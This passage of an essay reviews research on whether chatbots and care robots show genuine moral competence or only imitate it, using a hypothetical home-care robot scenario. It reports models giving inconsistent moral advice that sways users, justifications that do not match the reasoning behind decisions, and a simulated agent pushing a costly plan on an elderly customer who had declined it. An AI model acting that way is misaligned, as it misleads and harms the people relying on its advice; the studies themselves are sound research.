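Chatbots provide the most direct evidence on whether people follow moral advice with no stable judgement behind it. Two weeks after ChatGPT's release, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl repeatedly asked it whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five, rewording the question slightly and starting a new conversation each time (*ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment*, 2023). ChatGPT sometimes argued for the sacrifice and sometimes against it.

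The researchers then showed 1,851 Americans one of these answers each and asked for their own view of a trolley dilemma. They analysed only the 767 who could later correctly identify both the adviser and the advice. In the footbridge version, 63 per cent approved of pushing the stranger off the bridge if ChatGPT had argued for it, compared with 25 per cent if it had argued against it. When the researchers attributed the same text to an unnamed "moral advisor", the figures were 72 and 17 per cent. Knowing that the advice came from a chatbot weakened its influence only slightly, if at all.

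Most participants didn't notice the influence. Eighty per cent said they would have made the same judgement without advice, but the judgements participants said they would have made still leaned towards the advice they had read. Only 67 per cent said that other participants would have made the same judgement without advice.

A further experiment by the same researchers complicates this apparently strong support for the claim that appearance is enough. In *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025) removed the arguments from some of the answers and kept only the recommendation. The table shows the share of their 1,269 participants who approved of pushing the stranger.

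| Adviser | Advised to push, with argument | Advised to push, no argument | Advised against, with argument | Advised against, no argument |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 70% | 77% | 27% | 23% |
| "Moral advisor" | 75% | 78% | 18% | 19% |

People rated ChatGPT's advice as more plausible when it came with an argument (about 4.0 instead of 3.3 on a scale from 0 to 6), but the argument made no detectable difference to what they concluded. Krügel and colleagues think people want relief from a painful choice and will accept almost any advice that offers it, then tell themselves that the advice was good.

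Even a bare verdict on right and wrong may suggest that someone has weighed the question, so the experiment shows only that spelling out the reasons added nothing. Reasons might also matter more to someone like the man, who hasn't heard the arguments before. Still, the result makes it less likely that Fluent's eloquence would be the reason he follows it, and he might follow a bare "don't tell her" just as readily.

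Neither experiment had a group without advice. Ikeda's (2024) *Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas* added one in Japan and confirmed only part of the finding. About half of the people without advice approved of pulling a lever to divert the trolley, and people who got advice shifted towards it whether it came from ChatGPT or an expert. In the bridge version, advice had no significant effect. Ikeda suggests that decisions driven by strong negative emotions are harder to influence, but this conflicts with the American results, where the bridge version showed the larger effect. The group without advice had also answered a separate survey a few weeks earlier, which makes the comparison less reliable.

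Ikeda also asked people how much they trusted artificial intelligence, but their answers didn't predict who followed the advice. People who generally worry about making wrong decisions were more easily influenced by both the expert and ChatGPT. A survey of trust could therefore miss the people most likely to rely on a robot.

Nobody in the three studies had to act on an answer. Lianshan Zhang, who studied the warm and formal chatbots, says in Dolan's article that trust may develop differently than it did in her study when people use a chatbot repeatedly or face real consequences.

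### Advice that people can get wrong

Researchers can measure overreliance on advice with puzzles that have correct answers, but not with trolley dilemmas, which have no agreed answer. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) describes three experiments in which Shaw and Nave let 1,372 people consult an AI assistant while solving reasoning problems. Accurate advice improved their scores, but faulty advice left them worse off than people who had no assistant. Consulting the assistant also made them more confident, even when it led them to wrong answers. Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", but they didn't test whether a humanlike manner causes it.

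Freire and colleagues also report a study by Colombatto, Birch and Fleming in which people who credited ChatGPT with more knowledge, memory and reasoning accepted more of its advice. People who credited it with feelings accepted slightly less. These are correlations, but they suggest worrying about whether people believe Fluent has considered the matter, rather than whether they believe it cares. Fluent might then do less harm by speaking in a trembling voice than by calmly saying "I have thought about this."

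No published study appears to have shown that a robot's moral display itself makes people rely on it. Robinette's robot displayed no moral reasoning, and people rated Manor's dog well without risking anything on it. There is even less field evidence. Krügel and colleagues cite a news report about a man who took his own life after weeks of conversation with a chatbot, but we cannot tell from one case how much the chatbot contributed, and no robot was involved.

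Researchers could run the missing experiment fairly cheaply. People would do a task for real money with a robot that is right either 60 or 90 per cent of the time. For half of them, the robot would comment on what is fair to the other players. For the rest, it would give the same recommendations without comment. The researchers would count how often people accepted a recommendation and how often they paid a small fee to check one. If the comments led people to accept more and check less, even when the robot was right only 60 per cent of the time, the result would support the critics' main practical worry. If the comments made no difference, that worry would be much weaker.

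### Reluctance to let machines decide

However, there is good evidence that people don't want machines to make moral decisions. *People Are Averse to Machines Making Moral Decisions* (Bigman and Gray, 2018) reports nine studies covering driving, law, medicine and the military. Participants objected to machines making these decisions even when the outcome was good, partly because they thought machines can't fully think or feel. They were more accepting if the machine only gave advice, or if it seemed more expert or more able to feel, but the aversion was hard to remove entirely.

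The reluctance may extend to advice. In four studies with 2,604 people, Myers and Everett found that participants trusted AI moral advisers less than human ones (*People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian and distrust utilitarian moral advisors*, 2025). Even when participants agreed with an AI adviser's decision, they expected to disagree with it more in future. Starr and colleagues also found less moral trust in a robot adviser than in a human one. However, Freire and colleagues cite studies in which people tended to give language models' answers to moral questions more credit than human answers.

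The aversion studies mostly measure who people think should decide, or whom they trust, while the chatbot experiments measure what people conclude after getting advice. Krügel and colleagues found both aversion and reliance in the same people, who rated ChatGPT's moral authority at 2.3 out of 6 and the "moral advisor" at 2.9, but followed advice from the two about equally. So the man may sincerely say that no machine should decide what his daughter knows, and then ask for Fluent's advice and follow it.

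Bigman and Gray's results also give manufacturers a reason to build robots that display moral reasoning. If people object to machines because machines seem unable to think or feel, a robot that sounds thoughtful and concerned should meet less resistance. This could reduce some unwarranted distrust of Candid, but it would also remove a healthy suspicion of Fluent. Families with the strongest aversion probably won't buy a care robot, so the people who live with one are likely to be less wary than the average participant in these studies.

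### Matching the display to tested competence

The obvious remedy is to let a robot sound only as competent as it has proved to be. Suppose testers give Candid several hundred requests about medicine, visitors and money, and it handles 95 per cent of those about medicine well but only 60 per cent of those about money. Its designers could let it discuss reasons when the man asks about his tablets. When he asks whether to lend a neighbour 2,000 pounds, it would say that it isn't good at such questions and suggest calling his daughter. The man could then learn more from its confidence about his tablets, because it wouldn't sound confident about everything.

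This requires the robot to recognise which kind of question it faces. Krügel and colleagues raise the same difficulty with training chatbots to decline moral questions or argue both sides. Developers can easily teach a chatbot to spot the trolley dilemma, but everyday dilemmas are subtle, and a user won't notice if the chatbot misses one. For example, a request to "tell Ruth I'm fine" is a moral question only if the person making it isn't fine.

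Mazzola and colleagues put more weight on transparency. They want robots to show what they intend and why, through movement and graphics as well as speech, with simpler explanations for users than for developers. They also warn that social skill without transparency can produce blind trust, and that a language model's explanations can be convincing without reflecting the robot's internal reasoning. Their position paper reports no experiment. In the study by Wang and colleagues, 63 per cent of participants followed the robot that showed its records and 73 per cent followed the one that didn't. The lower figure for the first robot is what one would hope for if explanations make people think, but the difference may again be due to chance.

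The timing of a warning probably matters as much as its content. In the smoke-filled corridor, people disregarded what they had learned about the robot a few minutes earlier, and hesitated only when it went wrong in front of them. A paragraph in the manual about Candid's limits is therefore unlikely to help the man much. Candid should mention them when he is about to act on its advice.

A robot could also ask for the man's own view before giving one. People adopt a chatbot's opinion and then believe they held it all along, so a record of what he thought beforehand would let him notice the change. It might not prevent the change, because about half the military cadets who had already chosen an option still moved towards their adviser's. Krügel and colleagues are more hopeful about teaching people how chatbots work and teaching them ethics, because they think people with firm convictions are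 harder to sway. They didn't test this, and the people most likely to depend on a care robot may be the hardest to reach with a course.

### Standards and law

Two voluntary standards address parts of the problem. BS 8611, a British guide to the ethical design of robots, appeared in 2016 and was revised in 2023. It asks designers to look for ethical hazards much as they look for physical ones, and it names deception, intended or not, as an ethical hazard. That is close to the Sharkeys' view. A designer who followed the guide would have to ask what the man is likely to believe when Fluent sounds worried.

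IEEE 7001, a 2021 standard on the transparency of autonomous systems, sets out levels that an assessor can check. Alan Winfield, who built the "ethical zombie", chaired the group that wrote it. At one level for users, a person can ask the system why it just did something, and at a higher level, what it would do in another situation. The higher level would be especially useful here, because the man could ask what the robot would do if his doctor had stopped the tablets, and Fluent would have trouble giving an answer that matched its later behaviour. But a company can ignore the standard or settle for a low level.

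Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act, a binding law adopted in 2024, requires providers to design AI systems that deal directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. The Act set 2 August 2026 as the start date for this duty. The duty will probably do little about displays of moral reasoning. A robot in the kitchen is obviously a machine, so the exception may well cover it. Even clear disclosure might change little, since it barely weakened the influence of the chatbot's advice in the experiments by Krügel and colleagues.

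Article 5 of the Act goes further and bans purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that distort people's decisions and cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. It would plausibly cover a robot designed to charm the man into buying things that ruin him. Fluent's makers could answer that they only wanted a pleasant manner, and a regulator would struggle to prove otherwise. A narrower rule might work better. It could require any company selling a care robot that talks about right and wrong to publish how often the robot acts well in independent tests, with separate results for medicine, money and privacy. The man's daughter could then compare Fluent with Terse before buying either, without guessing from their voices.

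## Can moral competence be told apart from imitation?

Published results of independent tests would help the man's daughter only if Fluent couldn't pass them by sounding like Candid. Philosophers and computer scientists have proposed several ways to detect imitation and have tried them mostly on language models, which now supply the speech of many robots.

### The moral Turing test

In 2000, Colin Allen, Gary Varner and Jason Zinser adapted Alan Turing's test of machine intelligence, which a computer passes if judges can't tell its answers from a person's. In their version, the moral Turing test, the questions are about right and wrong. Allen and his colleagues suggested that a machine that passed would be morally intelligent by some definitions.

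*Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues, 2024) explains that Allen and his colleagues saw a flaw in the Moral Turing Test. A machine could fail because judges recognised it by its superior answers. Allen and his colleagues therefore proposed a comparative version, in which judges decide whose answers are more moral and the machine passes if it does at least as well as the human. This version doesn't penalise a machine for giving better answers, but the result depends on which human the researchers choose to compare it with.

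Aharoni and colleagues ran simplified forms of both tests on GPT-4, then OpenAI's most powerful model. Philosophy students had written a few sentences on each of ten acts, such as robbing a passer-by at gunpoint or wearing a T-shirt to a funeral, explaining why it was or wasn't wrong. The researchers paired a highly rated student answer for each act with GPT-4's first answer. The 286 American adults in the analysis compared the pairs without knowing that a computer had written anything. They found GPT-4's answers more intelligent, fair, trustworthy and virtuous, and agreed with them more, so GPT-4 passed the comparative test. It failed the original test because, once people were told that a chatbot had written one answer in each pair, they typically identified which one seven times out of ten.

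The preference for GPT-4 was mild. Averaged over all the qualities, a typical participant chose its answer only one or two more times than the student's across the ten pairs. Many of the questions were also easy enough for a person with poor moral judgement to answer, such as why armed robbery is wrong.

In *A moral Turing test*, Garcia, Qian and Palminteri (2026) paid 153 people for each answer whose source they identified correctly. The answers came from humans and from two GPT-3.5 models, which were already old when the study appeared. People were right 64 per cent of the time with the weaker model and 71 per cent with the stronger one. Their guesses depended partly on an answer's length, its typing errors and its use of "I". An engineer could therefore help a machine pass by adding typing errors, without improving its moral judgement.

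People agreed less with answers they believed came from a machine, regardless of who wrote them. But in dilemmas like the footbridge, they agreed more with the models' answers than with the human ones, apparently because they assumed people had written the answers they liked. So judges in such a test may judge an answer to be human partly because they agree with it.

Neither version of the test would distinguish Fluent from Candid, because judges see only their speech, which is nearly the same. Terse would do worse than both.

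### The facsimile problem

Haas and colleagues, in the *Nature* paper that Joshua May co-wrote, start from the fact that a good answer doesn't reveal how a system produced it. As Henselmans, Prinzhorn and Libert (2026) summarise the problem in *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis*, nothing in the design of a language model guarantees that the process behind a moral answer matches the structure of the reasoning it presents. The models' training data also includes the moral puzzles that experts wrote for humans, along with the experts' commentary, so a correct answer to a well-known puzzle may be little more than recall.

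Freire and colleagues trace the distinction between competence and performance to the linguist Noam Chomsky, who separated what speakers know about their language from how they use it. A tired speaker may garble a sentence whose grammar he knows. Similarly, a bad moral answer doesn't prove that a system is incompetent, though some researchers think others have wrongly drawn that conclusion from tests of language models.

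Haas and colleagues recommend adversarial tests, which use unfamiliar questions designed to make an imitator fail. According to UAB Reporter, one of their examples involves artificial insemination and a father who turns out to be a half-brother. In their course notes *Moral evaluations*, Moore and Gottlieb give two cases of this kind, in which an infertile man's father helps the man's wife conceive. In one, the father insists on sleeping with her and asks her to hide it from her husband. In the other, he donates sperm through a licensed clinic, and everyone involved knows and consents. A system that matches words might condemn both as incest, but a competent one should judge them differently because of the consent.

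Testers could treat the man's request for secrecy in the same way, by changing one detail at a time.

| Change to the original request | Should the robot's decision change? |
|---|---|
| The doctor stopped the tablets yesterday | Yes |
| The tablets are harmless vitamins | Yes |
| He asks on a Tuesday instead of a Monday | No |
| He says "pills" instead of "heart medicine" | No |

A robot has to respond correctly both to changes that should alter its decision and to changes that shouldn't. Plain never changes its decision, so it would pass every "no" item, where the decision should stay the same, and fail every "yes" item, where it should change.

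Suppose testers write 20 new variations, and Candid handles 95 per cent of such cases correctly while Fluent handles 50 per cent. Candid would then get at least 17 right in about 98 per cent of tests, and Fluent in about one test out of 800, so testers could tell them apart. This assumes that Fluent hasn't seen the variations before. If its manufacturer trained it on last year's test, its score would rise even if its judgement in unfamiliar cases had not improved, so testers would have to keep writing new questions.

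Haas and colleagues want proof of competence partly because they think it would probably be the best evidence that a system will perform reliably at scale.

Adversarial tests can't establish which answers are right. Haas and colleagues point out that moral norms vary between cultures, and suggest that developing tests for different cultures may take a joint global effort. In some families a daughter may have a stronger claim to know about her father's tablets than in others, so testers might disagree about some "yes" items, though they are less likely to disagree about whether the day of the week matters.

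### Picking out what matters

Most ethics tests of language models supply the morally relevant facts, so they don't test whether a model can identify them. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, in *Beyond Verdicts*, surveyed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 that tested models' ethics. Almost all presented cases in which somebody had already selected the important facts, and only one gave models a raw stream of information. All but one required verdicts, about half required justifications, and three tested whether models could identify when they needed more information.

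A home-care robot has to work out for itself which details matter morally. A man may mention his tablets between a complaint about next door's dog and a question about the football, and the robot has to recognise that only the tablets could endanger his life.

Kilov and colleagues tested how well models do when they have to sort relevant from irrelevant features themselves. In the first experiment, they gave 12 published cases to six models: GPT-4o, o1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Llama 3.3 and DeepSeek V3. The models had to pick out the relevant features, weigh them, explain why they mattered, reach a judgement and name any missing information. Then 590 people compared the models' answers with each other and with the best answers from members of the public. No model did significantly worse than the human answers on any of the five tasks, and GPT-4o did significantly better on several.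 Its biggest lead was in picking out relevant features, where the researchers' statistical estimates suggest that people would prefer its answer to the human one about 58 per cent of the time.

For the second experiment, Kilov and colleagues wrote 12 new cases and buried the relevant facts among irrelevant ones. Several of the models now did significantly worse than humans at identifying what mattered. The earlier cases had evidently made the models look more competent than they were, either because the relevant facts were already picked out or because the cases were familiar from training.

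Newer models have since replaced all six, so the second experiment is weak evidence of how good today's best models are. But the weakness persisted in 2026. According to Zhu and Lazar, *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026) found that irrelevant emotional details could shift models' moral judgements by more than 30 per cent, even when the right answer was fairly clear. If the man sounded cheerful because his team had won, a robot with this weakness might take his missed doses less seriously.

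### High-minded reasons

Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, looked for signs of imitation in how models justify themselves, using psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's six stages of moral development. People at the lowest stages want to avoid punishment or serve their own interests. Those at the middle stages follow social expectations and rules, and those at the highest appeal to abstract principles. Most adults reason at stage 4, where rules and social order matter most.

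Thirteen models answered six classic dilemmas, including whether a man called Heinz should steal a medicine that could save his wife. The models included Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1 and the small Ministral 8B. Kasat and colleagues classified 86 per cent of the answers as stage 5 or 6, which only about 20 per cent of people reach. Even Ministral 8B averaged 5.2, and the highest average was 6.0. Asking a model to reason step by step or to play a moral philosopher made no significant difference.

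Kasat and colleagues call this "moral ventriloquism". They suggest that companies train models to give answers that raters consider ethical, and that raters reward talk of rights and universal principles. Models then learn to talk this way whether or not they can apply the principles.

That explanation is plausible, but the stage scores are weak evidence for it. Kohlberg described how moral reasoning develops in humans, and a competent machine wouldn't have to develop in the same order. A human moral philosopher would probably also appeal to principles in all six dilemmas. Each model's stage stays steady across dilemmas, which Kasat and colleagues treat as a sign that the model isn't responding to the particular problem. But two answers at the same stage can recommend different actions for different reasons.

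Kasat and colleagues' findings on choices are more relevant to Fluent. Most models' reasons broadly agreed with their choices, but some models gave high-stage justifications for choices that the researchers considered typical of lower stages. The gap was largest in GPT-OSS-120B, Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3-80B, and smallest in DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3-235B, two large models trained to reason before they answer.

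Even this result is open to doubt, because Kohlberg assigned stages to people's reasons, not their choices. Heinz might leave the medicine alone because he fears prison, which is a low-stage reason, or because he thinks another patient has an equal right to it, which is a high-stage one. If a model wrote that life outweighs property and then chose to let the wife die, that would be much clearer evidence that its reasons had nothing to do with its choice.

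### Whether the tests underrate the models

Zhu and Lazar think recent research has become too pessimistic. Lazar also worked on the survey and the experiments with buried facts, so he isn't simply defending the models. He and Zhu reanalyse *MoReBench* (Chiu, Lee and colleagues, 2025), one of the most ambitious tests. For each of 1,000 dilemmas, philosophers wrote a checklist of points that a good moral analysis should cover. Models then analysed the dilemmas freely, and an automated judge counted how many points they covered. Even the best models missed a surprising number.

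Zhu and Lazar object that the philosophers wrote checklists, which are supposed to be complete, while the models wrote essays, which can leave out considerations the writer knows about. They therefore had models write checklists too, and measured how much of the human checklists the models' checklists covered in 100 of the cases.

| Model | Score for its checklist | Score for its free analysis |
|---|---|---|
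| Claude Opus 4.6 | 89 | 71 |
| GPT-5.4 | 88 | 68 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84 | 72 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86 | 54 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 81 | 54 |

The models' checklists also had more than twice as many unique points as the human ones. The benchmark required checklists to be general, but 44 per cent of the human ones were not. Rewriting those checklists to be general raised the models' scores for their free analyses by 18 points on average.

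This is good evidence that the benchmark underrated what models know. Chomsky's distinction applies here, since the models could name many considerations that they left out of their analyses. But the table also gives a reason to doubt the new measure. Llama 3.2 3B, a very small model, did almost as well at checklists as the largest models, and Llama 3.1 8B beat Gemini 2.5 Pro. Either very small models have excellent moral knowledge, or a long list of the usual considerations is enough for a high score. GPT-5.4 also helped decide which points were unique to each side, and its own checklists did best in that comparison.

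Zhu and Lazar accept that writing a checklist shows knowledge, while a free analysis shows whether a model can organise what it knows into a sensible recommendation. The man needs an adviser with the second ability, since Fluent might list privacy, danger and family trust perfectly and still give him the wrong advice about secrecy.

### Cross-examining a justification

Henselmans and colleagues proposed in September 2026 to question a model about its reasons, much as a barrister questions a witness. Their test scores how well the model can defend whichever verdict it gives, so it doesn't need a correct verdict.

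The researchers gave nine models 200 dilemmas with no clearly preferable answer, and recorded the reasoning each model produced before its verdict and the justification it gave with the verdict. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, identified the type of each argument and asked the critical questions for that type. For instance, if Candid argued that telling the daughter would get her father to take his tablets, an examiner should ask how likely that is and what else might happen. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 then judged whether the replies were believable, relevant and sufficient to support the conclusion, and humans settled cases where the two disagreed about a failure.

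All the models did well above the minimum. They failed mostly because they gave too little support for their conclusions, and these failures were associated with hedging. They defended their earlier reasoning better than the justifications they presented to the reader. Every model whose reasoning the researchers could analyse used different types of argument in its reasoning and its justification in at least 20 per cent of dilemmas. A robot like this might decide by estimating consequences and then tell the man that it was following a rule. This need not be dishonest, since a decision can have more than one good reason, but if the man objected, he would be correcting a reason the robot hadn't used to decide.

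Companies hide some of their models' reasoning, so the comparison is less direct than it sounds. GPT-5.4's reasoning was encrypted, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro provided only summaries, which may be inaccurate. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 were also among the nine models they judged.

Henselmans and colleagues expect an imitator to fail when someone challenges the individual steps of its argument. But the models' good scores could mean either that they had real reasons or that a model able to imitate an argument can also imitate its defence. Henselmans and colleagues themselves cite evidence that leading models out-argue expert human debaters. Cross-examination can catch contradictions and false premises, but like Moor's proposal to judge machines by how persuasively they justify their decisions, it probably favours eloquence.

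### Comparing words with conduct

Snoswell and colleagues note that a model's grasp of moral concepts doesn't predict whether it will act on them. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans, 2026), a companion paper to the cross-examination study, examines only what models do, not what they say about morality. It puts nine models in charge of simulated tasks. In one, a technical-support agent can recommend a more expensive plan to a confused elderly customer who has already declined it because of her budget. The others involve a chemical leak and a customer's question about how a financial company uses personal data.

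Libert and colleagues don't say which choice is right. They require only that an agent's choices meet four conditions.

- Verdict stability means that rewording the situation doesn't affect the choice.
- Monotonicity means that as the stakes rise, here from a small fee to half the customer's monthly pension, the agent may change its choice at some point but may not keep switching back and forth.
- Decisiveness means that the agent doesn't choose almost at random when it faces the same situation repeatedly.
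- Pareto viability means that if everyone affected prefers one option and the people in charge allow it, the agent doesn't choose the other.

To measure stability, Libert and colleagues ran each of five wordings 100 times at each of five levels of stakes, then subtracted the variation between wordings expected by chance. Suppose an agent recommends the sale in 90 per cent of runs with four wordings and 10 per cent with the fifth. The average is 74 per cent, and the variance of the five rates is 0.128. Chance would account for about 0.74 × 0.26 / 100, or 0.002. The remaining 0.126 must come from the wording, which should not affect the recommendation.

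No model met the conditions in all three tasks. Rewording alone could change how often a model made a given choice by up to 99 percentage points, and success in one task didn't predict success in another. If a home-care robot behaved like this, the way the man phrased his request could determine whether his daughter heard about the missed doses.

Passing such a test would be only a start. Plain would pass on stability, monotonicity and decisiveness because it sends its list every Sunday whatever happens. It would fail only the last condition, because it would send the list even when father, daughter and doctor all wanted it to stop. A robot that always put its manufacturer's profits first could also be coherent whenever people's interests conflicted. Libert and colleagues accept this and describe their conditions as a floor. They multiply the four scores and take the fourth root, so a zero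 on any condition makes the total zero. Adding up points for Malle and Scheutz's five elements of competence would lack this safeguard.

They conclude that such agents are not yet the kind of thing that can meaningfully follow human values. That seems too strong a conclusion to draw from three tasks with one yes-or-no choice each. The results also depend on how a company sets up the model. Changing only the setting that controls the randomness of its output could change how often it broke the conditions by up to 48 percentage points. Testers should therefore examine the finished robot with the settings buyers will get.

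These agents acted only in text, and there is much less evidence about physical robots. Only five of the 69 papers in the survey by Snoswell and colleagues used anything other than text. Zhu and Lazar cite one test, EgoNormia, in which models watched videos filmed from a person's point of view and had to judge what social norms required. The best models did far worse than people. A robot whose language model writes well about privacy might therefore still read out the man's test results without noticing a visitor in the kitchen.

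### Robots whose reasoning engineers can check

Engineers can inspect some robots' reasoning directly instead of inferring it from behaviour. Paul Bremner, Louise Dennis, Michael Fisher and Alan Winfield described one such design in *On Proactive, Transparent, and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots* (2019). A separate ethical layer checks the actions of an otherwise ordinary robot. It simulates the consequences of each possible action, and then a program with explicit rules decides which action to allow. The program represents the robot's beliefs, desires and intentions, and logs its reasoning. Unlike Winfield's earlier "ethical zombie", this design leaves a record that someone could use to write a justification.

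Bremner and his colleagues also formally verified the reasoning, which means proving that a program always has a stated property. Suppose Terse's decision about secrecy depends on four yes-or-no facts: whether the man has missed several doses, whether his doctor has stopped the tablets, whether his daughter already knows, and whether he is willing to call the doctor. A computer can check all 16 combinations to confirm that Terse never promises to keep a dangerous lapse secret. No number of good answers from a language model could provide the same assurance, because it might get the next question wrong.

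The facsimile problem hardly arises for a reasoner like this, since anyone with the right training can read how it reached its decision. But the proof covers only how the program gets from the facts it receives to its decision. If the robot has no record that the doctor stopped the tablets yesterday, it will make a mistake that is consistent with the proof. The simulation may also predict the wrong consequences. People still have to choose the rules, as they do for the planners that state a principle, and verification can't show that they chose good ones.

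The method also works best for narrow tasks, because engineers must program every consideration in advance, and nobody can list everything that might matter in a household. Language models can respond to considerations that no engineer anticipated, but not reliably.

One compromise is to use a language model for conversation and a verified program for decisions. This would prevent a persuasive speech from changing the decision directly. However, the language model would still have to turn "tell Ruth I'm fine" into facts the program can use, and the proof wouldn't cover mistakes in that step. The robot's explanations could also stop matching its decisions, which would make the display of moral reasoning scripted again. Engineers would have to check each sentence about the robot's reasons against the log or generate those sentences from the log.

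### Whether people would pass

In Moore and Gottlieb's notes, a student asks whether anyone could prove that humans are morally competent by the standard applied to language models. The question is fair, since people often make up their reasons afterwards, as Gogoshin points out. In Garcia and colleagues' study, people were less willing to sacrifice one person to save several when they had to do it with their own hands, and philosophers disagree about whether that detail should matter. Even the philosophers who wrote checklists for *MoReBench* often broke their own instructions.

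Libert and colleagues designed their conditions so that they wouldn't need a human baseline, so their results don't show how people would do. Some people would surely answer differently after a rewording. It would therefore be unfair to conclude that a model has no moral competence because it sometimes rationalises or contradicts itself, unless one would say the same about most adults. Moral competence comes in degrees in humans and could do so in machines too.

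Someone deciding whether to rely on a robot, however, should compare it with what it would replace. The man would otherwise ask his daughter, his doctor or nobody, and the robot should do better than that alternative. Testers could give people the same 20 variations on the request for secrecy and compare the scores. Equal scores might still hide a difference, because people are used to each other's mistakes. The daughter knows that her father plays down his symptoms and that her aunt exaggerates, but she would hardly expect a robot to change its decision because he used the word "pills".

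Every copy of Fluent has the same blind spots, so its mistakes can affect many more people than those of a neighbour who advises only a few. A company should therefore test its robot more thoroughly than anyone would test a neighbour.

Another reason it is fair to hold robots' explanations to a stricter standard than people's is that engineers can build a robot that records how it reaches its decisions and bases its explanations on that record. People have no such accurate record, so others have to rely on the reasons they give. A manufacturer that chooses to build a robot that makes up its reasons afterwards can't excuse this by pointing out that people do the same.
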